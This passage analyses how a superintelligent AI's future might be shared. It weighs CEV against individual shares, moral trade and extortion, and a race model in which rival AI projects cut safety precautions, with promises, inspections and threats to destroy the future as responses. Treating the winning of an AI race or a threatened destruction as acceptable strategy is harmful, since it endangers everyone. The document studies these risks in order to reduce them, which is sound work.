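Yudkowsky considered individual shares in 2004 and thought humanity might reasonably end up with them, but he objected to starting with them. If an AI first extrapolates everyone together, people can decide later to divide the future. But if it begins by giving each person control over one share and nothing else, nobody's volition covers the rules that define the shares and how they affect one another. He calls this a "one-way hatch" because any mistake in those rules would last forever, so the builders would have to get them exactly right on the first try.

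Yudkowsky's main example is infants. Without the parents' wishes, an AI might turn a six-month-old into a super-infant instead of an adult, and in a collective process those wishes could prevent this. In a separate share, anything outside the infant counts only if the infant's own extrapolated volition gives it weight. Yudkowsky has the same worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would call a rescue.

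A later civilisation might see nothing wrong with super-infants, but Yudkowsky objects that giving people separate shares would settle whether they are acceptable before anyone had thought about it.

The reader who wanted people to have power only over themselves said that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him not to impose it on humankind either, but admitted that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong, because it allows coercion. He had once been a strict libertarian, opposed to even the smallest effect on someone without their consent, but was no longer sure. If people could move from separate shares to a collective process but not back, he would start with shares. The reader thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

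The reader had reason to be uncomfortable, because an individual can't choose a separate share alone. If most people prefer to keep deciding things together, someone who wants one may never get it. Yudkowsky accepts this risk even for himself. The argument for keeping options open could also favour a lone builder, who can promise to include everyone later, so it matters a great deal who controls the choice.

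Shares also don't have to be permanent. Builders could let nine-tenths of the owners change the rules, or have the arrangement lapse after a century unless people renewed it. This would give Steve some protection in the meantime. But anyone who proposes this concedes Yudkowsky's main point, since the owners would again be making decisions for one another.

### How much a share is worth

Suppose two people with conflicting values each get half of the future and care only about their own half. If a person values resources in proportion to their amount, having half is 50% as good for them as having everything. If the value they place on resources grows with the square root of the amount, having half is √0.5, or about 71%, as good.

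Value can also grow faster than resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines someone who believes a happy brain's value rises with the square of its size. Half the matter would make a brain worth only a quarter as much, so this person would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

| How value grows with resources | Value of half | Value of one eight-billionth | A certain half, or an even chance of everything? |
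|---|---|---|---|
| Complete at a trillionth of the future | 100% | 100% | The half |
| With the square root | 71% | 0.0011% | The half |
| In proportion | 50% | 0.0000000125% | No preference |
| With the square | 25% | Almost nothing | The chance |

An even chance of getting the whole future is worth 50% as much as getting it for certain to all four people. The person with square-root values would trade a guaranteed half of the future only for a better than 71% chance of getting all of it.

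Dividing the future among 8 billion people is much harder on anyone who wants a lot. The person with square-root values gets only about a thousandth of 1% of the value of having everything, though that is still about 89,000 times better than a one-in-8-billion chance of everything. Only people whose wants have a limit would be nearly satisfied with an equal share. Someone who hopes for a very long life among friends would do well. Tomasik compares the benefit to insurance, since a small certain share replaces a tiny chance of an enormous one.

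However, wealth may change what people want. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Very rich people satisfy their limited wants first and spend the rest on wants that don't run out. Those could be altruistic, but they could also be self-interested. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want more galaxies than a rival has. As weak evidence, the essay cites today's billionaires, who give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion a year that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

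People may spend most of their resources on things that matter little to them. If a woman gives 99% of the weight to a good life and 1% to collecting galaxies, nearly all her resources will go into galaxies. But any share large enough for the good life would still give her at least 99% of the full value.

### Suffering in someone else's share

All these figures assume that people care only about what happens in their own share. A person who opposes suffering anywhere gains little from a peaceful share if other owners fill theirs with tormented minds. Yampolskiy's unfeeling characters would prevent this only if every owner had to use them. That would require a rule binding everyone, which can't come from giving each person a separate share.

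For someone who cares about what happens in every share, and values outcomes in proportion to the resources used, an equal division is worth the average of what all the owners would do with the whole future. Letting one person chosen at random decide everything has the same expected value. If the owners included the hostile 1% from Yudkowsky's example, the future as a whole would be slightly worse than nothing, even if everyone else made their share a heaven.

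Division does help people who already exist. Steve lives in his own share, so the hostile owners can't put him in their hell and would have to create new victims. This is an enormous gain for Steve, but no gain for someone who cares as much about the new victims as about him.

Giving each side a distant galaxy can leave religious conflicts unresolved, as well as conflicts over suffering. A believer may think heresy is an offence wherever it happens, and two religions may want to build on the same hill.

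### Trading with other owners

People who care about one another's shares may be able to trade for changes in them. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares about poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice without the deal, and both think the deal improves the world.

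Tomasik applies the same idea to the far future, comparing suffering in other people's shares to pollution. People who oppose this suffering could give the owners stars and planets in return for using methods that cause none, even if these are slightly less efficient. Suppose Clara, who valued her cruel rival's future at −2, has half of the future and he has the other half. If she values resources in proportion to their quantity, this split is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 to her. Now suppose that resources are worth 5% less to him without cruelty. He would need 0.5 / 0.95, or about 52.6% of the future, to break even. Clara could give him slightly more than that and keep about 47%. If his share without cruelty is worth nothing to her, she goes from −0.5 to about 0.47.

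This works because cruelty is a small part of what he wants. If cruelty made up more than half, he would refuse to give it up even in exchange for the whole future.

Two sides can also gain from compromise when they care about the same thing. In another of Tomasik's examples, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of taking over the future, so on a scale from 0 to 100, fighting is worth 50 to each. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the insects the ecologists care about least, and to keep some of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60, both should prefer it to fighting.

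MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that trade can give people most of what they want when they value different resources, places or times. For example, most people might want a familiar sort of utopia and be content with the Milky Way, leaving the other galaxies to a small group that wants as much happiness as possible. If one side places 99% of its value on the Milky Way and the other places 99% on everything beyond it, dividing both regions evenly gives each side 50% of what it values. If they then trade so that each side holds the whole region it prefers, each gets 99%. The two sides might also find a use of resources that suits both, such as a society whose members are very happy and very wise.

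Trade achieves much less when both sides value the same resources in proportion to how much they get, but want to use them differently. Similar values don't guarantee a good bargain, since two people who value worship most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If two people start with equal shares and neither values what the other does with theirs, even a perfect compromise can at most double the value each gets.

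### Projects that need everyone

Much larger gains are possible when many people care slightly about the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with copies of themselves or with something everyone values, perhaps civilisations of happy people. Each person values copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as the shared good, and other people's copies hardly at all.

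In an example with a million owners, each galaxy is worth 1,000 to its owner if filled with the owner's copies, or 1 to every owner if devoted to the shared good. If all the owners make copies, each gets 1,000. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets 1,000,000. But an owner who then goes back to making copies gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999, so each does best by leaving the shared good to the others. If everybody does this, they all end up with 1,000 again.

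Forethought suggests spreading power widely but letting a government tax the owners. The group had hoped voluntary contracts would be enough, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing a shared good and so avoid paying for it. This supports Yudkowsky's objection to starting with separate shares, because the owners need some way to change the rules together.

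It is also an argument for including many people. If ten builders with these values owned the future, switching to the shared good would give each only a hundredth of what they would get from copies, so they would never switch. In this example, owners gain from switching only if there are more than 1,000 of them.

The size of the gain depends on people's preferences, though. Some may always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared causes, however much good it does, so coordination won't make them spend more. People may also agree on a bad cause, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or prefer one that benefits only their own nation.

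### What can spoil the bargain

Clara's payment gives her rival a reason to threaten cruelty he doesn't want. As with the hostile minority, the people most willing to do harm may gain the most from bargaining. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calculates that if people carry out their threats by spending 1% of all resources on the worst possible harms, and harms weigh 100 times as much as goods, the whole future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, more scrupulous people could lose most of their resources to extortion. He and Moorhouse aren't sure that any legal system could reliably prevent this and still be acceptable to everyone.

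A ban on the wrong things could also destroy the gains. A majority may forbid something it doesn't care about, even though a minority values it highly. MacAskill's example is psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban although he thinks they are arguably not very harmful to society. Builders might also forbid people to give away any part of their shares, to protect them from foolish deals. Clara then couldn't give her rival part of her share in exchange for stopping, and the two religions couldn't trade for the hill. A ban on cruelty would help her much more, but the owners would need a common authority to impose it, and that authority could also ban harmless things.

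Someone also has to make sure that people keep their promises. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, but Tomasik is more worried about distance. He imagines a congress at the centre of our supercluster. The most distant members would need 55 million years to send their representatives there, and as long again to hear what they had decided. A galaxy that broke the agreement might destroy the inspectors. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before anyone sets out to settle it. MacAskill points out another advantage of agreeing early. People don't yet know what they will want after reflection, so they may accept a fair procedure that they would later refuse.

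### A rival with a share

Suppose a judge values their own side's future at 1 and a rival's at r. If the rival builds the AI and extrapolates only himself, the judge loses 1 − r compared with winning. If whoever wins must instead give each side half, the result is worth (1 + r) / 2 to a judge who values resources in proportion to their amount and cares equally about both halves. This value is the same whoever wins, so the judge has no reason to care who builds the AI, provided the winner keeps to the rule. The judge loses (1 − r) / 2 compared with having everything, which is half the loss when the rival extrapolates only himself.

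| Judge | Rival gets everything | Half each | Half each, with cruelty banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Boris | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clara | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For Anna and Boris, half each is worth the same as everyone's extrapolated volition was in the earlier comparison. Clara valued everyone's extrapolated volition at 0.4, so she prefers it to an unrestricted division but likes it less than a division that forbids cruelty. The last column assumes that the rest of Clara's rival's half is worth nothing to her.

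With 8 billion equal shares, the rival's share and the judge's hardly matter, so a judge who cares about the whole future would depend on what billions of strangers want. For someone who cares only about their own life and whose wants are easily satisfied, winning is barely better than losing.

The winner still has to be willing to divide the future. A builder who wants only a long and comfortable life gives up nothing by dividing it. Boris would give up 0.4, and Clara would give up 0.5 even if cruelty were banned.

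## Rival projects racing to build the AI first

A builder who expects to win may still have a selfish reason to share the future, because a rival who will otherwise get nothing has little to lose by taking risks. Suppose two projects are racing, and each would extrapolate only its own side's values. Each can get ahead by spending less time on safety, but if the winner's AI goes wrong, there may be no future left to share. Planning to include the loser's values can therefore change how carefully both projects build their AIs.

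*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, uses a small mathematical model to describe a race between rival projects to build the AI first.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

In the model, each team has some ability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so more safety makes it slower, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much worse it judges a rival's safe win to be than its own. On the scale used for the three judges, Anna's enmity is 0.1, Boris's is 0.8 and Clara's is 3.

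Suppose there are two teams and both know that one of them is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d. Overtaking is then worth just under s − d to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d/e.

The leader can therefore set safety at d/e, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the paper's result. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster depends on enmity as follows.

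| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | None |

Neither team wants this risk. At an enmity of 0.4, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower, and both figures would double if the leader took every precaution. But the follower could then overtake the leader with a safety level of just under 0.8 and do better than the 0.6 it would get by staying behind.

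Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but the same reasoning gives a limit for them. A follower can't reduce its precautions below zero, so a leader who is 0.2 ahead can always keep a safety level of 0.2, however much the follower hates the leader. This assumes the follower has no other way to cause a disaster, such as sabotage.

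The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant argued that an AI may have to be safe in some respects to be useful in the real world. This argument probably holds for faults that users would notice early, but it is less reassuring about faults that appear only when an AI is powerful enough to do great harm.

### Promising to represent the loser

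The leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity, so the leader can reduce the danger by making its victory more attractive to the follower. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and each side values the other's future at 0.6, which gives an enmity of 0.4. The leader promises the follower half of the future, and the follower believes it. If both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, the leader's victory is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 to the follower. Enmity falls to 0.2, equal to the lead, so the leader can be completely safe.

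The leader gains from this too, because it gets a future worth 0.8 for certain instead of a 50% chance of one worth 1. The follower's expected value rises from 0.3 to 0.8, although it has promised nothing in return.

A leader could instead promise to extrapolate everyone's values. In the next table, each judge leads by 0.2, and the follower would extrapolate only its own values. The follower values the leader's future as much as the judge values the follower's, and both assign the same value to everyone's future.

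| Leader | Risk if it extrapolates only itself | Worth to leader | Risk if it promises to extrapolate everyone | Worth to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | None | 1 | None | 0.95 |
| Boris | 75% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.30 |
| Clara | 80% | 0.20 | 67% | 0.13 |

Only Boris gains by making the promise alone. Anna has no risk to remove, and Clara gives up too much for a modest improvement in safety. But if both teams made the promise, they would be building the same future, and neither would have a reason to cut precautions to win. Boris would then be certain of 0.6 and Clara of 0.4, whichever team won. Representation can therefore be worth more when both teams promise it than when only one does.

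### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues find that, in much of their model, rivals behave worse when they know more about each other. They compare cases where teams know nobody's ability, only their own, or everyone's. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than recklessness.

A team that doesn't know any team's ability, including its own, has to choose one level of safety, s, in advance. If it reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

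The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | None | 60% | None | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's ability, not even their own. When everyone's ability is public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that it must cut precautions to stay ahead. When teams know only their own ability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team seldom wins if skill matters a lot. But the risk can still be higher than when abilities are public. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, it is 78% if teams know only their own ability and 67% if they know everyone's.

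In the model's safest case, teams don't know their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers who compare their AI models on public tests now know a good deal more, so this is the least realistic case in the model.

More teams usually mean more danger, as the table shows. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and teams know only their own ability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce their number and could also reduce enmity. They say splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

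### Must an American AI come first?

In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka objects to the claim that "American AI must be built before aligned Chinese AI". The people who make this claim are worried about an aligned Chinese AI, meaning one that does what its builders intend. Habryka prefers either side's victory to a disaster, but would rather nobody built a superintelligence for a long while.

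Enmity determines how much risk the claim can justify. Suppose an American could replace a certain, safe Chinese victory, worth 1 − e, with an American victory that is safe with probability s, and so worth s. The exchange is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster, 1 − s, is less than e. Anna would accept a risk of up to 10%, Boris up to 80%, and Clara nearly any risk. One commenter on Habryka's essay complained that the argument for accelerating American AI is seemingly unbounded, and that AI companies use it to justify removing red tape. The argument has a limit for anyone with an enmity below 1, but people who use it need to say what their limit is.

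The best argument for the claim is that a large lead leaves room for caution. If America is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, it has room for a safety level of only 0.25. If better research doubled its lead, it would have room for 0.5. This is a good reason for a leader to get further ahead, if it uses the extra time for precautions. But it applies equally to China if China leads. If America is behind, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because it shrinks the lead that the Chinese project could have used for safety.

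Supporters can also argue that America would have to slow down alone. Suppose that if both countries race, America has an 80% chance of winning, but whoever wins has a 50% chance of building a safe AI. If America slows down and China doesn't, America's chance of winning falls to 40%, but the winner, under less pressure, has an 80% chance of building a safe AI. If both slow down, both chances are 80%. With these invented figures, the choices are worth the following to an American with each judge's values.

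| Judge | Both race | Only America slows down | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Boris | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Clara | 0.20 | −0.64 | 0.32 |

Anna should want America to slow down even if China won't. Boris is almost indifferent to a unilateral slowdown, and Clara would be horrified by one. All three do best if both countries slow down, so a low opinion of Chinese values isn't enough to justify racing. Supporters of racing must also believe that China would refuse a joint slowdown or cheat on it. Habryka's essay is mostly about the value of a rival's future and doesn't settle whether China would do either, although he acknowledges that the game theory is "tricky".

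A more attractive version of the claim is that an American project would represent the whole world, while a Chinese one would represent Xi Jinping or his party. Someone like Boris would then compare a future worth 0.6 with one worth 0.2. But this argument works only if the American project really intends to include Chinese people. If it does, it has good reason to announce this now and help China verify it, because a Chinese team that expects to be included has less reason to cut corners. In an online debate about whether CEV should include Chinese people, one participant pointed out that excluding them would give China more reason to fear an American AI. The same participant doubted that a project in a hurry would have time for CEV at all. This is a problem for anyone who wants to win the race in order to carry out CEV, which would be slow and difficult.

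### Equal weights or weights by power

Even if the two sides agree to include each other, they still have to decide how much each will count. Equal weight for every living person would give China's population about four times as much influence as America's, and Americans about 4% of the total. A leading American project would probably reject this. A reader of Arbital's page who wanted to remove people's incentive to defect would instead weight each party by how much trouble it could cause.

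The race model shows how much extra influence this might require. Suppose each side cares only about the share of the future it controls, so that enmity is 1. With a lead of 0.2, racing is worth 0.2 to the leader and nothing to the follower. The leader should accept any safe agreement that gives it more than 20% of the future, and the follower should accept any share at all. An even split would satisfy both, even though the leader is certain to win the race. With a lead of 0.8, racing would be worth 0.8 to the leader, so it should reject an even split.

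So a more dangerous race makes the powerful more likely to accept equal weights, because they have less to gain by fighting. American leaders who cared only about their country's share would still reject 4%, since they could expect 20% from the race. But a leader who valued the outcome for other reasons might accept equal weights. Boris values everyone's extrapolated volition at 0.6, well above the 0.25 he could expect from racing with a lead of 0.2, and that 0.6 doesn't depend on how many votes his side has.

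A rule based purely on power would leave out the infants and remote tribes whom Arbital includes for the sake of fairness. Arbital also responds to the objection that no way of combining people's wishes is fairer than any other, because each is somebody's choice. It says that someone who concludes he might as well make himself God-Emperor is being a jerk, and suggests looking for the least jerkish option. This is persuasive as ethics, but it gives a powerful party that doesn't mind being a jerk no reason to comply.

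Rewarding power also has a practical drawback. If governments that can wreck an agreement get a larger share, other governments have a reason to acquire that ability before the negotiations. They might start their own AI projects, which would usually make the race more dangerous. Measuring power on a fixed date would help a little, but countries that expected a second negotiation would still prepare for it.

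Participants in a related online debate disagreed about which rule was realistic. One expected a few powerful people to negotiate an ad hoc division, and had never heard of people solving a bargaining problem by giving everyone in the world equal weight. Another pointed out that countries don't hold referendums on when to use nuclear weapons. A defender of equal weights replied that almost any reasonable division would be enormously better than a fight, so fighting over the details would be foolish. The defender thought equality was the easiest rule to agree on, and that a simple rule was also easier to audit.

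Equality is still useful as a demand, even though the sceptics are probably right about what governments would sign if they negotiated today. The parties could start from equal weights and give the powerful only as much extra weight as peace requires. If the leading side needs just over 20%, the agreement could give it that and divide the rest equally among everyone, including the leader's own citizens. The powerless would get less than their fair share, but far more than they would get from a bargain based only on threats.

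### Why the loser may not believe a promise

A promise to include the loser reduces enmity only if the loser believes it during the race. Suppose Boris leads by 0.2 and promises to extrapolate everyone, but his rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that he means it. The rival then values Boris's victory at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. Enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and Boris can maintain a safety level of 0.33. If he keeps his word, his expected value is 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.2, compared with 0.25 if he had promised nothing. He gains from the promise only if his rival is more than 80% sure he will keep it.

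If Boris makes the promise without intending to keep it, his expected value rises from 0.25 to 0.33, because his rival's partial trust makes the race safer and he still takes the whole future. Liars therefore have more reason than honest people to make the promise, so a sensible rival will give little weight to the words alone.

The delay before anyone can keep such a promise makes it even harder to trust. If the builders follow Arbital's advice and leave CEV to their second AI, one side will already have a powerful AI by then, and the other may have no way to hold it to the agreement. The winner could keep postponing the second project by saying, perhaps truthfully, that it isn't ready.

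The two sides could also disagree later about whether the winner had kept its promise. Nobody has an exact definition of extrapolation, so the winner could run a procedure that turned everyone into its admirer and call the result CEV. A useful agreement would have to specify the procedure, or at least who decides whether a procedure is acceptable.

### What could make it believable

Arbital doesn't say what commitments or checks would hold later builders to CEV. Both sides could audit the AI's instructions before anyone switches it on. A simple rule such as equal weights is most useful here, because inspectors could notice a clause added to it more easily than a slight distortion in a more complicated formula. The inspectors would also need to know that the AI followed its instructions and that the winner wasn't secretly training another one.

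Secret projects may be the harder problem. One participant in the debate about China wanted agreements and surveillance to change the incentives of the race. Another replied that the surveillance would have to detect a few programmers writing code in a few rooms. This second participant considered limits on AI much harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons, which are already hard to verify, and doubted that governments would tolerate lie detection or other ways of making people's intentions transparent. The difficulty depends on how much hardware the AI needs, because an enormous data centre is much harder to hide than a few computers.

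Inspections could also backfire by revealing who is ahead. Suppose two teams start with an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own ability or the other's. Inspections convince each team that the other will share, which reduces enmity to 0.2, but they also make both teams' abilities public. The risk of disaster then falls from 50% to 19% if μ is 1, but rises from zero to about 10% if μ is 2. Inspectors should therefore try to check what an AI will do without reporting how advanced it is, though this may be difficult. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about abilities can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

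A joint project would avoid much of this. If American and Chinese engineers built one AI together, and neither side could change its instructions alone, each side would have its own people watching the work and they would not be racing each other. Armstrong and colleagues list joint projects, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce enmity. But each government would have to trust that the other had no second project at home, and smaller countries would have to trust both governments.

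### Refusing the future to whoever raced hardest

Habryka suggests that it might be right to make a harsher commitment, to "blow it all up" so that the most reckless competitor can't have the future. He doesn't want to "just hand over the future to whoever races the fastest", because that would reward people for endangering everyone. He would apply the commitment only to people who made a disaster meaningfully more likely when they seized the future. He would leave alone someone who ended up in charge through no one's particular fault, even if others thought he was a bad man.

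In the model, the threat could deter a follower from overtaking. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and takes every precaution. A follower who overtakes has a safety level of about 0.8, and with probability k someone then destroys the future to punish it. Overtaking is therefore worth 0.8(1 − k) to the follower, while staying behind is worth 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0.4, a k of 25% is enough to deter the follower. At 0.8, k has to be 75%, and at 1 the punishment has to be certain, because staying behind is worth nothing to the follower. The threat is therefore weakest against the rivals most likely to be reckless, unless a promise to include them has already reduced their enmity.

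If the reckless team wins and its AI turns out to be safe, carrying out the threat to destroy the future would eliminate everything that Habryka hopes for even from Putin's extrapolated values. Anna would give up a future worth 0.9 to her, and billions of people who had nothing to do with the race would lose theirs. Rivals who understand this may not believe the threat. Someone might have to automate it to make it believable, and an automatic system could destroy the future by mistake.

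It is also hard to tell who raced hardest. A team that wins through skill can look like one that wins by cutting corners, and each side would probably accuse the other. If the punisher wrongly condemned a careful winner 5% of the time, the policy would destroy 5% of the safe futures it was meant to protect. The power to destroy everything would attract people who wanted to use it for blackmail, and people like Clara, who would sometimes prefer an empty future and would welcome an excuse.

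A milder commitment would be to stop a reckless project before it finishes. Employees could refuse to work on it, investors could withdraw, and governments could cut off its electricity. These measures would require reliable evidence about the project's precautions, and a government might use them against a careful foreign competitor. But a mistaken shutdown could be reversed, and the people who ordered it would have to answer to those they had stopped.
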